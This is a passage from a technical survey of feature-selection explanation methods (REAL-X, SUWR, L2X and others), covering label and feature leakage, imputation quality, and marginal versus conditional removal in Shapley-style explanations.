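The heart samplers can be trusted to fill in a missing lead but not a missing stretch of time. All the leads record the same heartbeat, so the other 11 nearly determine the missing one, but when a stretch is missing from every lead, no record of it remains. The walking result is excellent but uninformative, because people walk so similarly that the sampler does almost as well when it is given no observed values.

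This check hides one part of the data, but a selector removes most features, so a sampler for LEX needs to be tested with most features missing. These tests are easy to set up by deleting values from the complete records, which are available.

Correlating averages also says nothing about whether the individual draws vary as much as they should. *Predicting missing values* (2026) stresses that imputation is not the same as prediction. The best single guess for a missing value is often a poor description of the values it might have had. *A Practical Guide to Modern Imputation* (2026) recommends deleting known values, filling each gap several times and scoring the whole set of draws with the energy score,

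E|V − v| − ½ E|V − V′|,

where v is the true value and V and V′ are independent draws. Lower is better. The first term measures how far the draws are from the truth, and the second gives credit for spread. The expected score is lowest when the draws follow the true distribution.

For patients with raised troponin in the two-bit record, 90% of scans are abnormal, and different samplers would score as follows:

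| How the sampler fills in the scan | Mean absolute error | Energy score |
|---|---|---|
| Draws 1 with probability 0.9 (correct) | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| Always 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Always 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Draws 1 with probability 0.5 (marginal) | 0.50 | 0.25 |

The sampler that always returns 1 has the lowest mean absolute error, but it would make the black box certain about every patient with raised troponin. The energy score ranks the correct sampler first, but only by a small margin. *A Practical Guide to Modern Imputation* acknowledges that the method has flaws and can be slow. *Do we Need Dozens of Methods for Real World Missing Value Imputation?* (2025) defines the overall score as the average of the scores for the separate variables, so a sampler could score well while getting the relationships between removed features wrong.

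An overall figure can also hide an error that affects only one pattern of missing values. *Imputation-Powered Inference* (2025) tested two diagnostics by adding an error to one of ten patterns at a time. One diagnostic was very sensitive to these errors, while the other responded clearly for only one of the ten patterns. The patterns that matter most for a selector are the masks it uses often.

Those masks need care because the selector does not choose them at random. *How to rank imputation methods?* (2025) explains that values can be distributed differently in records with different patterns of gaps, which makes it harder to compare imputed values from one pattern with observed values from another. In the example with the symmetric feature, every removed value is positive, but a perfect sampler draws negative values half the time. That sampler would pass a test on random masks and fail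 one on the selector's own masks. Oosterhuis and colleagues define this mismatch as feature leakage, so running both tests could help detect a selector that leaks.

The quality of sampled values cannot always be tested. *Assessing Sample Quality in Conditional Generation under Compositional Shift* (2026) proves that if a combination of conditions never occurs in the data, no score computed from the data can certify samples drawn for it without further assumptions. The kept values in an explanation come from a real patient, so their combination occurs at least once. But if the patient is unusual, there may be no other patients with those values to compare the samples with.

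Repeating the analysis with a different sampler is a useful check in such cases. *Revealing the Gap in Human and VLM Scene Description* (2026) removed objects from pictures to study which of them affect people's and models' descriptions. The image generator's own biases influenced how it filled the holes, so the paper repeated the experiment with a different type of generator, and the main difference between people and models remained. For tabular data, the R package *xplainfi* (2026) makes it easy to switch samplers because all its conditional samplers have the same interface. Agreement between two samplers is weaker evidence if both were trained on the same few records.

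Borrowing values from similar records avoids training a generative model, but it can be less accurate than borrowing from random records (marginal draws). Papillon and colleagues compared the two in 15 combinations of dataset and feature grouping, and borrowing from similar records was further from the correct answer for conditional filling in 12 of them. They recommend using marginal draws when no conditional sampler passes the check, and stating that the explanation is then marginal rather than conditional. This advice suits a fixed model, which they studied. With a jointly trained surrogate, marginal draws also bring back some of the clues about the mask that sampling was supposed to remove.

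## The case for restricting what the selector can see

Random-mask training and sampled replacements change what the surrogate learns, but the selector still processes the whole record before hiding most of it. Two 2024 papers, one by Puli and colleagues and the other by Oosterhuis and colleagues, separately showed that this access to the full record can make explanations misleading even when the surrogate computes p(y | x_S) exactly.

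In the three-bit example, c determines whether the label follows a or b. If a selector shows only whichever of the two the label follows, a surrogate that is correct given that bit alone predicts the shown value with probability 0.7. But a reader who never sees c may conclude that it is irrelevant.

### Definitions of encoding and leakage

Let E_S be 1 if the selector chooses the set S for a record and 0 otherwise. Puli and colleagues say that a selector encodes if, for some explanations that occur with positive probability, the label and E_S are dependent given the shown values. For those explanations,

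p(y | x_S, E_S = 1) ≠ p(y | x_S).

Their Lemma 1 splits this into two conditions, and encoding requires both. First, the shown values must leave some doubt about whether the selector would choose S. Second, among records with those values, the odds of the label must differ between the records for which the selector chose S and the rest. The three-bit selector meets both conditions. It shows the value of a for half of the records with a = 1, and the label is 1 for 90% of that half but 50% of the other half.

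A selector that shows the same features for every input fails the first condition, so it does not encode. A selector that picks between two features according to the sign of a third, pure-noise feature does not encode either, because its choice carries no information about the label, even though it can't be predicted from the shown value.

Oosterhuis and colleagues use the same inequality to define label leakage. Feature leakage is the same inequality with the hidden values, x_U, in place of y. The noise-driven selector has feature leakage because its choice reveals the sign of the noise.

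Their Corollary 2.5 turns both definitions into a condition on the selector alone. A selector has no leakage of either kind if and only if, for every possible record and selection,

P(E_S = 1 | x_S) = P(E_S = 1 | x_S, x_U, y).

The probability of selecting S may depend only on the values of the features in S, so two records that agree on those features must have the same chance of getting S as their explanation. The proof follows from the Bayes' rule relation behind the objection to joint training. The choice of S changes the odds of the label y exactly when y changes the chance of choosing S. The same argument with x_U in place of y covers feature leakage.

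One pair of records is enough to prove that a selector leaks. The earlier selector for the sum of two fair bits, which recovered the sum perfectly while showing at most one bit, fails the test for every record:

| Record | What the selector shows | A record with the same values there | What the selector shows for that record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | First bit | 1, 0 | Second bit |
| 0, 1 | Second bit | 1, 1 | First bit |
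| 1, 0 | Second bit | 0, 0 | Nothing |
| 0, 0 | Nothing | Any other record | One bit |

### Leakage that does not mislead

A selector's choice of features can reveal the values of the features it hides, even when it doesn't encode the label. In the two-bit hospital record, the black box outputs 1 only if troponin is raised and the scan is abnormal. Suppose a selector shows both values for patients with both signs, only the scan for patients with raised troponin and a normal scan, and only troponin for everyone else. Each explanation is a smallest sufficient subset, as the original definition of the goal requires.

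This selector shows a normal scan by itself only when troponin is raised, so anyone who knows its rule can infer the hidden value, which is feature leakage. But the selector does not encode, because a normal scan already fixes the output at 0, whatever the troponin level.

Changing the rule for patients with neither sign doesn't help. If the selector shows their scan instead, a normal troponin value shown alone reveals that the scan is abnormal. Choosing at random between the scan and the troponin value still leaks some information. For this record, no selector can satisfy Corollary 2.5 and also give every patient a smallest sufficient subset.

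Oosterhuis and colleagues give two reasons for forbidding feature leakage. The first is that feature leakage implies label leakage when features correlate with labels, but the hospital record is a counterexample. The second is that hiding information does not really exclude it if the mask reveals it. How much this matters depends on what the doctor wants to know. If the doctor wants to know which values suffice for the output, a normal scan is a complete answer, but it does not show everything that determined the choice of explanation.

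### Why a size limit brings encoding back

The EVAL-X score is the expected log-likelihood of the label under p(y | x_S). Puli and colleagues prove that a selector with the best possible EVAL-X score does not encode. Showing every feature achieves the best score, and another selector can match it only if, for almost every record, the shown values give the same label probabilities as the full record. The hidden values, including any that determined the mask, then cannot improve the prediction.

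The theorem says nothing about selectors that cannot reach the best score. In the three-bit example, reaching it takes two bits: c and the bit it points to. If the selector may show only one bit, these are the EVAL-X scores:

| What the selector shows | EVAL-X score | Does it encode? |
|---|---|---|
| a or b, according to c | −0.441 | Yes |
| Always a | −0.611 | No |
| Always c | −0.693 | No |

Puli and colleagues prove that no other one-bit selector scores higher than the one in the top row. So when the selector is limited to one bit, even a surrogate that predicts as well as possible from that bit alone rewards encoding.

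A penalty per feature can have the same effect. Knowing c improves an honest surrogate's predictions by 0.116 nats, so REAL-X keeps c only if the penalty is below that, whereas joint training drops c whatever the penalty.

Puli and colleagues tested REAL-X by letting it select at most one feature. One simulated dataset had the three bits plus two bits of noise, and another had a binary switch and normally distributed features. They also built images from four patches. The two on the left showed a colour, and the two on the right were photographs of a cat or a dog. If the colour was blue, the upper photograph determined the label, and if it was red, the lower one did.

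On at least 80% of the simulated inputs, REAL-X made the same choice as the selector that shows a or b depending on c. Some of the mismatches may be ties, since a and b score equally well when they agree. On the images, REAL-X always showed the photograph that the colour indicated and never the colour itself.

For the simulations, the researchers tried every allowed subset instead of training a selector network, so poor optimization can't explain the result. But every task needed two features, and the limit was one. The experiment therefore shows what REAL-X does when it can't select enough features, but not how often it encodes when it can.

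These results seem to contradict Ellinson and colleagues, who list REAL-X among the methods that avoid information leakage, but the disagreement is mostly about what "leakage" means. Ellinson and colleagues use it to mean that the surrogate exploits the pattern of removed features, which REAL-X's random masks prevent. Puli and colleagues and Oosterhuis and colleagues ask what the choice of mask reveals, whether or not the surrogate uses it. A REAL-X explanation can avoid the first kind of leakage and still have the second, as when it shows feature a, predicts 0.7 from the value of a alone and leaves out c.

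### Revealing features in rounds

To satisfy Corollary 2.5, Oosterhuis and colleagues designed a selector that never processes a value it will later hide. They call the method sequential unmasking without reversion, or SUWR. It explains a record as follows:

1. All the features start out hidden.
2. A network computes a probability of stopping from the values revealed so far, and a random draw decides whether to stop.
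3. If the process continues, the network uses the same values to compute a probability for each hidden feature, and a draw determines which to reveal next.
4. The rounds repeat until the process stops or reaches a maximum number, T. The surrogate then predicts the label from the revealed values.

No step can hide a feature again. If one could, the hidden value might already have influenced later choices.

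For the two-bit hospital record, SUWR could start by revealing troponin for every patient. If troponin is normal, the output must be 0 and the process stops. If it is raised, the next round reveals the scan. This gives the right output every time and shows 1.5 values per patient on average, compared with 1.45 for the smallest sufficient subsets. The difference comes from the 5% of patients with raised troponin and a normal scan, whose explanations now include the troponin value that led SUWR to reveal the scan.

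A doctor who orders tests one at a time works in much the same way. Researchers had already developed similar procedures, known as dynamic feature selection, to avoid unnecessary measurements rather than to prevent leakage.

The proof that SUWR has no leakage follows the rounds. Suppose each round reveals one feature. The process can arrive at features 1 and 2 in either order, so

P({1, 2} | x) = [r(1) r(2 | x_1) + r(2) r(1 | x_2)] × stop(x_1, x_2),

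where r is the probability of continuing and revealing the given feature. Every factor depends only on x_1, x_2 or neither. The same holds for larger sets, because each decision on the way to S uses only values that end up in S. The probability of S therefore cannot depend on anything hidden.

This also makes joint training safe in principle. Since the choice of S adds no information to x_S, the best jointly trained surrogate outputs p(y | x_S). Oosterhuis and colleagues trained the selector and surrogate together in their experiments. For each record, they sampled a full sequence of T rounds, scored the surrogate's prediction after every round, and weighted each score by the probability of stopping after that round. They trained the choice of features with a score-function gradient, as in INVASE.

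In the three-bit example, SUWR does best to reveal c first and then the bit that c points to. Revealing c gains nothing by itself, but the two bits together gain 0.368 nats, so they are worth showing if each costs less than 0.184. The best selections for REAL-X and SUWR then depend on the price:

| Price per bit | REAL-X | SUWR |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.116 | c and the bit it points to | c and the bit it points to |
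| 0.116 to 0.184 | Only the bit c points to | c and the bit it points to |
| 0.184 to 0.252 | Only the bit c points to | Nothing |
| Above 0.252 | Nothing | Nothing |

SUWR never uses the value of c to decide to show only a or only b while keeping c hidden. When the penalty for showing features is between 0.184 and 0.252, it gives the reader no explanation.

### The blind first choice

SUWR's first choice cannot depend on the record, because nothing has been revealed yet. Oosterhuis and colleagues admit this seems odd but argue it is unavoidable. They prove that if every combination of feature values is possible and the selector shows exactly one feature, a selector without leakage must choose that feature in the same way for every record. So in the one-feature tests of REAL-X, no method could have tailored its choice to the record and still met the strict definition.

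They also conjecture that SUWR can reproduce every leakage-free selector, provided every combination of values is possible. They found a construction for two binary features but could not extend it to the general case.

The conjecture fails when some combinations of feature values never occur. Suppose a record has three bits, exactly one of which is 1, and the selector shows that bit. Its choice reveals nothing beyond the bit's value, since a 1 already implies that the other two bits are 0. SUWR cannot copy this selector because it has to choose its first bit without seeing any values and keep that bit in its selection. If the three cases are equally likely, SUWR needs to see 1.67 bits on average to identify which bit is 1. Programs often create records like this by storing a category, such as blood group, as a row of bits with a single 1. Treating the whole row as one feature would avoid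 the problem.

### The lowest error possible without leakage

For very small problems, Oosterhuis and colleagues can calculate exactly which selector is best among those that don't leak. They use linear programming, which minimizes a weighted sum under linear constraints. Each possible explanation (a set of shown values with blanks elsewhere) has one unknown, the probability of giving that explanation to a record that matches it. All matching records share this probability, so every candidate solution satisfies Corollary 2.5. The only other requirement is that the probabilities of the explanations available to each record add up to 1.

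With two bits, the method has nine unknowns and four constraints. With ten bits, it has 59,049 unknowns and 1,024 constraints, and with twenty it would have about 3.5 billion unknowns. It also requires the exact distribution of the data, which limits it to toy problems.

The linear program was used to test other methods on records of ten fair bits, grouped into five pairs. The label was the square of the number of pairs in which both bits were 1. Each method was trained and tested on all 1,024 possible records. For a given number of selected features, an error below the linear program's minimum proves leakage.

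L2X, INVASE, REAL-X and TabNet, a 2021 network that selects features and makes predictions in one model, went below the minimum. SUWR came close to the minimum but stayed above it. TabNet predicted the label perfectly from only two bits, which would be impossible unless its choice of features encoded information about the label.

The REAL-X result is harder to interpret. A single 0 shows that a pair does not count, so the smallest sufficient subsets contain 6.25 of the ten bits on average. A selector without leakage has to choose the first bit of each pair without seeing either one, and needs 7.5 bits on average to predict the label perfectly. A selector with leakage could use fewer by always showing a smallest sufficient subset, even with no encoding and a surrogate that predicts only from the values shown. The test therefore proves that REAL-X has leakage in the strict sense, but not that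 its explanations were misleading.

### SUWR's experiments

Oosterhuis and colleagues also ran the methods on Syn1 to Syn6 with separate training and test data, averaging over five runs. These are the results for Syn4, where the switch is feature 11:

| Method | Switch selected | True positive rate | False discovery rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2X | 56.5% | 79.2% | 34.7% | 0.781 |
| INVASE | 56% | 91% | 10.2% | 0.792 |
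| TabNet | 99.7% | 91.5% | 29.5% | 0.789 |
| REAL-X | 100% | 99.9% | 41.9% | 0.748 |
| SUWR | 100% | 98.0% | 20.0% | 0.810 |

A predictor given exactly the relevant features reached an AUROC of 0.818, and one given all 11 features reached only 0.558. SUWR also predicted best on Syn5 and Syn6, with 0.816 and 0.896, compared with 0.791 and 0.877 for the next best methods. It learned to reveal the switch first, which is the desired order because the switch determines which features to reveal next.

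SUWR's settings gave it some information about how many features to select. The researchers set T to four for Syn1 to Syn3 and to five for Syn4 to Syn6. On Syn2, Syn3 and Syn6, T equals the number of relevant features in every record, and the researchers applied no per-feature penalty there. REAL-X had only a per-feature penalty to guide it, so the gap in false discovery rates partly reflects these settings.

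REAL-X also selected the switch feature for every record in Syn4 and Syn5. Its objective permits encoding that leaves the switch out, but this did not happen at the selection penalties used here. On these datasets, SUWR's advantage over REAL-X is that it selects fewer irrelevant features and predicts better.

SUWR selected single pixels from images of handwritten digits and three-by-three-pixel patches from Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images. It was more accurate than REAL-X and a concrete autoencoder, which picks the same pixels for every image. On clothing, SUWR did better with six patches than the autoencoder did with ten. On digits, its lead over the autoencoder became marginal above thirty pixels.

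REAL-X did worse than the autoencoder on both datasets. Oosterhuis and colleagues suspect that leakage made it overfit and that the random masks hindered its training. The masks may well be the larger problem, since masks drawn by coin flip are rarely sparse.

The order of the rounds can also be part of the explanation. For one image of a 3, the first three patches ruled out every digit except 3 and 8. The fourth patch was blank, which ruled out 8. The researchers tested that patch's importance directly by filling it with grey pixels, and the prediction changed to 8.

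SUWR is slower than a selector that outputs the whole mask at once, because the network runs again in every round. Revealing a 784-pixel image one pixel at a time could take 784 runs. The experiments used at most 50 rounds, and the patches revealed nine pixels per round. Larger steps save computation but may reveal pixels that the prediction does not need. Oosterhuis and colleagues leave scaling the method to high-dimensional data for future work, and none of their images was larger than 28 by 28 pixels.

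Not all later image methods have adopted the restriction. *From Pixels to Perception* (Vandenhirtz and Vogt, 2025) describes REAL-X's random masks and SUWR's rounds as two ways to avoid the same shortcut, but its own method, P2P, uses a selector that processes the whole image. P2P divides the image into regions of neighbouring pixels and shows the classifier a growing share of them until its prediction is certain enough. Although this resembles SUWR, each P2P mask can depend on regions that it hides, so the guarantee in Corollary 2.5 does not apply.

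### Remedies for text

Researchers who work on text have mostly let the selector read everything and added another network to discourage codes. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* even gives the selector the label that a separate classifier predicts from the full text. The label helps the selector find words that support the prediction, but it also makes a code easier to learn.

The paper combines this input with the third network described earlier, which penalizes the selector for discarding informative words. These are the results on beer reviews when the selector kept about 10% of the words:

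| Method | Accuracy | Share of selected words that people had marked as relevant |
|---|---|---|
| Original two networks | 82.1% | 86.1% |
| With the third network | 83.5% | 86.5% |
| With the predicted label as input | 87.1% | 68.4% |
| With both | 86.2% | 85.7% |

A classifier that read the full reviews was 87.6% accurate. Giving the selector the predicted label brought accuracy close to that level, but the selected words became much less relevant, as one would expect if the selector were using its choice of words to encode the label. Adding the third network restored most of the lost relevance and reduced accuracy only slightly.

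In another test, people guessed the sentiment from the discarded words alone. They were right 58.0% of the time with both additions and 63.5% with the original method, so the combined method left fewer clues in those words, though still some.

A theorem in the paper shows that a short selection minimizes the training loss if it predicts the label as well as the full text and leaves clearly less information in the discarded words. But the theorem treats the information conveyed by which words were chosen as part of the selection. A selector can therefore meet the theorem's conditions and still leave out the words that determine which other words matter.

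Liu and colleagues added an attacker in 2025. Suppose the selector often picks a full stop from positive reviews, and the second network has learned to treat a full stop as a positive sign. The attacker searches negative reviews for fragments that the second network will classify as positive, and it finds the full stops. Training then pushes the second network to output 50% for these fragments. Once a full stop no longer affects the prediction, training no longer rewards the selector for picking it.

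The attacker may also find real sentiment, such as a favourable phrase in a mostly negative review. Liu and colleagues show that, given a positive phrase, the second network will still predict a positive review with a probability of at least 0.75, provided such phrases are at least as common in positive reviews as in negative ones. The prediction keeps its direction but moves towards 50%, so the network no longer estimates p(y | x_S).

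Adding the attacker to the original two-network method raised the F1 score of the selected words in all nine beer-review settings, by 0.9 to 9.0 points. F1 combines the share of selected words that people had marked with the share of marked words that the selector found. With a stronger method, in which the selector and second network share part of their structure, the largest gain was 6.9 points. The attacker's success rate fell to about 50%, close to chance for two classes.

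The gains are consistent, though each text result comes from one random seed. Agreement with words that people marked measures plausibility more directly than faithfulness. The attacker targets meaningless patterns, so it does not penalize the selector for leaving out a switch that it used.

Switches occur in language. Puli and colleagues generated 10,000 short reviews that used one adjective for the writer's day and another for a film, some ending with "oh wait, reverse the adjectives". They then asked Llama 3, Meta's 2024 language model, to classify the sentiment about the film and list the words behind its answer. In more than 70% of the reviews they analysed, it listed the adjective that applied to the film but left out the sentence that determined which adjective applied.

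The prompt told the model to include all the words it looked at, but also asked for as few words as possible. The second instruction in effect penalizes each additional feature, so the conflict between the two may partly explain the omissions. Puli and colleagues suggest that avoiding such explanations may take an extensive search over prompts, or further training guided by a score that penalizes encoding.

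## Whether the explanation describes the black box or the data

An explanation free of encoding can still address a different question from the reader's. A hospital may want to know why its black box rates a patient as high-risk, or which measurements predict death. A selector and surrogate can address either question, depending on what they are trained on.

Puli and colleagues describe the difference as a choice between two joint distributions. In both, the records x come from real patients and follow a distribution F(x). A data explanation pairs each record with the patient's actual outcome, while a model explanation pairs it with an outcome drawn from the black box's probabilities, p_θ(y | x), giving the joint distribution F(x) p_θ(y | x).

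The two kinds of explanation can disagree completely. Suppose the black box's training records came from a hospital that sent its most severe cases to one ward, and the black box learned to output 1 for that ward and 0 for the other. A second hospital now uses it, but puts patients in whichever ward has a free bed. There, troponin matches the outcome for 90% of patients, and the ward is unrelated to both. If half of the patients have raised troponin and half are in each ward, a selector that may keep one feature faces these expected log-likelihoods:

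| Feature kept | Training on real outcomes | Training on the black box's outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Troponin | −0.325 | −0.693 |
| Ward code | −0.693 | 0 |

A surrogate trained on outcomes selects troponin, which is the right answer for research on chest pain. Someone checking the software needs to find the ward code, which a surrogate selects when it is trained on the black box's outputs.

A model explanation still depends on the patients, because p_θ(y | x_S) averages the black box's outputs over F(x). In the two-bit record, raised troponin alone predicts an output of 1 with probability 0.9, but that probability would be 0.5 at a hospital where the two signs were independent. The explanation could therefore change even if the black box stayed the same.

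### Four training regimes

Senetaire and colleagues separate the choice of target from the choice of which networks to train. This gives four regimes:

| Regime | Networks in training | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Free in-situ | Selector and predictor | Real labels |
| Fixed in-situ | Selector only | Real labels |
| Self post-hoc | Selector only | The fixed predictor's own outputs on full records |
| Surrogate post-hoc | Selector and surrogate | A separate black box's outputs on full records |

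Senetaire and colleagues point out that masks in the second regime explain the selector and classifier as one combined model. They are easy to misread as explanations of the classifier alone because it is fixed. Suppose the black box predicted a 10% risk of death from a patient's full record, but the patient died. Training on the real outcome rewards the selector for hiding the features that led to the black box's low estimate. The resulting mask shows evidence for a high-risk prediction, even though the black box predicted a low risk.

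Senetaire and colleagues recommend a post-hoc regime when the black box must stay unchanged. If it can be changed, the fixed in-situ regime may improve its predictions as well as explain them. L2X is a surrogate post-hoc method, and REAL-X can run in either the second regime or the fourth. Senetaire and colleagues list INVASE with L2X, although the original INVASE trains on observed labels. All of their LEX experiments used real labels, so they test how well LEX finds signals in data, and only indirectly how well it explains an existing black box.

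### What the surrogate can learn about the black box

L2X's derivation treats its score as a measure of information about the black box's output. According to Covert and colleagues, this reading requires the surrogate's prediction from x_S to equal the black box's average output over all records with those values, but the black box need not be accurate. Reading the score as information about the real outcome also requires the black box to output the true probabilities. L2X's joint training can violate the condition on the surrogate, a problem that random-mask training was meant to fix.

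A well-trained surrogate can come very close to the required average. Frye and colleagues trained a random forest to predict whether people had taken LSD from ten yes-or-no answers about other drugs. They then trained a surrogate on masks drawn independently of the answers. The mean squared error between the surrogate's predictions and the forest's outputs on the full records was 0.0441, close to the lowest possible error of 0.0436. This was a fairly easy case because there were only ten binary features.

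The surrogate learns only from the black box's outputs on complete, real records. If two black boxes produce the same outputs on all such records, the surrogate's training data is identical for both. The best surrogate and the best selections are then also the same, even if the two black boxes rely on different features.

Covert and colleagues define an extension of a model to subsets of features as one that gives the same output as the model when every feature is present. Running the black box on completed records always meets this condition, but a surrogate may not. A user can partly check a surrogate with little effort by giving it full records and comparing its outputs with the black box's. A large difference would be a good reason to distrust the explanations, but a small one does not resolve the problem of shared outputs.

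### A copy that the black box never reads

The simplest case of this problem is a record that contains the same information twice. Suppose the hospital stores each troponin result in its laboratory system and again on the admission form. The black box uses only the laboratory entry and outputs its value, 1 for raised and 0 for normal. Janzing and colleagues analyse the same setup in abstract form, with f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 and X_2 always equal to X_1.

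Under the definition of a smallest sufficient subset, the two entries are equally good:

p(y | x_1) = p(y | x_2) = p(y | x).

A selector may therefore show the admission form for every patient, although the black box would give the same outputs without that field. More training data won't help, because only a record in which the entries differ could show which one the black box uses, and no patient has such a record.

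An exact copy of a feature produces a tie, but a penalty on the number of features can make the selector strictly prefer a feature that the black box does not use. Suppose the black box takes three test results and outputs 1 if at least two are positive. The record also contains a flag, set by a nurse, that is 1 in exactly the same cases, but the black box does not use it. Explaining an output takes either two of the tests or the flag alone, so the selector prefers the flag under any positive penalty per feature.

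Marginal sampling can identify the feature that the black box reads, but only if the black box itself makes the predictions. For the two troponin entries, these are the features that suffice on their own:

| What makes the prediction | Conditional sampling | Marginal sampling |
|---|---|---|
| The black box | Either entry | Only the laboratory entry |
| A surrogate trained on the completed records | Either entry | Either entry |

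If the selector keeps the admission form and a random draw replaces the laboratory entry, the black box bases its prediction on the random draw and is wrong half the time. A surrogate trained on such records learns to ignore the random entry and use the admission form. Replacing unselected features with marginal draws in a jointly trained method such as Hide&Seek therefore doesn't ensure that the black box uses the selected features.

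Marginal sampling also has a drawback here, because half of its completed records contain two troponin entries that disagree, which never happens in reality. This is harmless when the black box ignores one entry. But if the programmers had added a rule that outputs 1 whenever the entries disagree, replacing either entry for a patient with two normal ones would produce a 1 half of the time. Both entries would then be identified as needed. This explanation would reflect a rule that is in the program but has never affected a patient.

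Methods that score every feature, such as Shapley value methods, can divide the credit. For a patient with raised troponin, the output is 0.5 above its average. Janzing and colleagues' formulas assign 0.25 to each entry under conditional sampling, but 0.5 to the laboratory entry and 0 to the copy under marginal sampling. A selector cannot represent an equal split, and Covert and colleagues warn that selection methods may pick only one of a group of correlated features.

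Neighbouring pixels usually have similar values, so images contain many near-copies. Vandenhirtz and Vogt show that an evenly spaced pattern of pixels can hide 80% of an image with little effect on a classifier's predictions. Such a mask satisfies the mathematical goal but doesn't show which object mattered. P2P avoids this by selecting whole regions. Grouping would also help with the two troponin entries, provided someone knows that they belong together, because "troponin" is the right answer whichever entry the black box uses.

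### The case for marginal removal

Most of the argument about dependent features has concerned Shapley values, but it applies equally to selections, because both need a prediction from part of a record. Janzing and colleagues argue causally for marginal removal by distinguishing a patient's real features from the numbers entered into the program. Heart damage affects both troponin and the scan, but typing in a troponin value changes only that entry. The effect of fixing some inputs is therefore the average output when the others keep their usual joint distribution, which can be calculated without a theory of heart disease.

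They tested this with linear models, where the contribution of feature j is its coefficient times the difference between the feature's value and its average, α_j(x_j − E[X_j]). In one experiment, they repeatedly drew four features at random from a dataset of smartphone movement recordings and fitted a linear model to predict one from the other three. Marginal Shapley values matched these contributions better than conditional ones did. This result is less informative than it looks, because the marginal Shapley value for a linear model is that same formula, so the test assumes that the marginal answer is correct.

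In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) trained a model on LendingClub data to predict whether borrowers would default. For each applicant, they ranked the features by marginal and by conditional Shapley values, then followed each ranking, setting up to ten features to their averages one at a time. The predicted risk fell much further with the marginal ranking. Conditional values give credit to features that the model doesn't use but that are correlated with ones it does, and changing those features doesn't affect the output. Because the model was linear, the test again favours marginal values almost by construction, but here it shows which changes would lower the predicted risk, which an applicant might want to know.

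### The case for conditional removal

Frye and colleagues reply that averaging a model's outputs over impossible records can say little about how it treats real ones.

Frye and colleagues demonstrate the problem with a detector of unusual records. In their synthetic data, 20 features normally give noisy readings of the same hidden bit. In the 1% of records that are outliers, the first five features reflect the opposite value. The detector separated outliers from normal records perfectly. They counted an explanation as correct if those five features had the five largest Shapley values. Marginal removal failed for a quarter of the outliers even with very little noise, and for two thirds at the highest noise level. Conditional removal failed far less often. Marginal removal mixes values from different records, which creates new outliers.

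The correct answer in this test comes from how the data were made, so a defender of marginal removal could argue that the detector may have used other features to flag the record. But the detector's outputs on the mixed records were distributed very differently from its outputs on real data, which is a serious problem for explaining its ordinary behaviour.

The stronger argument is that marginal removal can miss hidden discrimination. Suppose a model uses a person's sex as an input, and the other features determine sex exactly. Someone could replace that input with a formula that calculates sex from the other features. The new model would make the same prediction for everyone, but marginal removal would now assign no importance to sex.

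Frye and colleagues came close to this with a neural network that predicted from US census data whether people earned more than $50,000. They trained it further with a penalty for changing its output when the recorded sex changed. The new network gave the same prediction as the old one for over 98.5% of people and was equally accurate on test data. Its marginal Shapley value for sex was zero, but the two networks' explanations were similar under conditional removal.

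This shows that a zero under marginal removal does not mean that a model is unbiased. A positive value under conditional removal also doesn't prove that the network reconstructs sex from other features. If men and women worked different hours, sex would get some credit even in a model that used only weekly working hours. An auditor would learn that the outputs vary with sex, but would still have to investigate why.

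Chen, Janizek and colleagues found the same kind of indirect credit in health data on 25,535 people. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. Body mass index was not an input, but when they included it in the explanation, it received credit under conditional removal because it correlates with the other features. Crediting an unused feature would be an error in a description of the model, but it can also expose a model's indirect dependence on an attribute that its designers left out.

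Conditional removal also has an advantage when the goal is to learn about the data rather than the model. Chen, Janizek and colleagues used the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients to simulate a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They fitted a sparse linear model, which tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the others. Ranking genes by conditional Shapley values recovered more of the 40 than ranking them by marginal values. However, marginal values did about as well as the conditional ones when applied to a different linear model that spreads its weights over correlated genes. That model took seconds to fit, while preparing the conditional calculation took six hours on a laptop.

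When the black box is very accurate, a conditional explanation of it is mostly a description of the data. If the black box outputs the true p(y | x), its conditional averages are the true p(y | x_S), whichever features it uses. Frye and colleagues checked this on the drug survey by training a separate forest for each of the 1,024 subsets of answers. The gains in accuracy from adding each answer agreed with the conditional explanation of the original forest.

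### What later work has added

*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) offers a third option that uses knowledge of how the features influence each other. In its analysis of linear models, the causal values equal the marginal ones when a common cause produces the correlation, and they equal the conditional ones when two features influence each other in a cycle. The method requires the theory of heart disease that Janzing and colleagues wanted to avoid, so it is better suited to questions about patients than about software.

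Researchers have not agreed on an answer since. *InstaSHAP* (2025) sides with Frye and colleagues, arguing that marginal methods overemphasize a model's algebraic structure at the expense of its statistical structure. Janzing and colleagues think an explanation should describe the algebraic structure. *shapr* (2025), which presents a software package for conditional values, warns that marginal values mislead when features are highly dependent. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) calls the conditional form standard, while *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (2026) notes that the most commonly used software uses marginal values. Both may be right, because the conditional distribution is hard to estimate, while anyone with the data can use the marginal one.

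*ExplainerPFN* (2026) adds that conditional methods inherit the errors of whatever model estimates that distribution. It also presents a method that estimates feature importance from the data and the predictions alone, without running the model being explained. Such a method can only be true to the data, because it cannot test how the model responds to other inputs. A surrogate trained on a black box's outputs for real records has nearly the same limitation, because its training never queries the black box on altered records, although its users could.

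People's preferences don't show which method is more faithful either. Covert and colleagues find some support for conditional removal in psychology, where people tend to blame the part of a story that has a more likely alternative. But in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), analysts gave the highest clarity rating to a method that draws every removed feature independently, which creates the most unrealistic records. Clarity is a form of plausibility, so the rating doesn't measure faithfulness.

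### Matching the method to the question

Chen, Janizek and colleagues conclude that the choice depends on the application, which seems right, since each side's tests define the correct answer in its own way. For selectors and surrogates, the choice comes down to three questions:

| Question | Training target | Removed features | What makes the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which measurements predict the outcome? | Real outcomes | Conditional | Any accurate model |
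| Which values are enough to predict the black box's output? | The black box's outputs | Conditional | The black box or a surrogate |
| Which inputs does the black box respond to? | The black box's outputs | Marginal | The black box itself |

When L2X and REAL-X are trained on a black box's outputs, they are meant to answer the second question. People who audit a model often need an answer to the third as well. In the census example, the second question is whether the program's outputs vary with sex by any route, and the third is whether the program responds to the recorded sex. If the features are independent, the two questions have the same answer.

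### Models that predict only from their own selection

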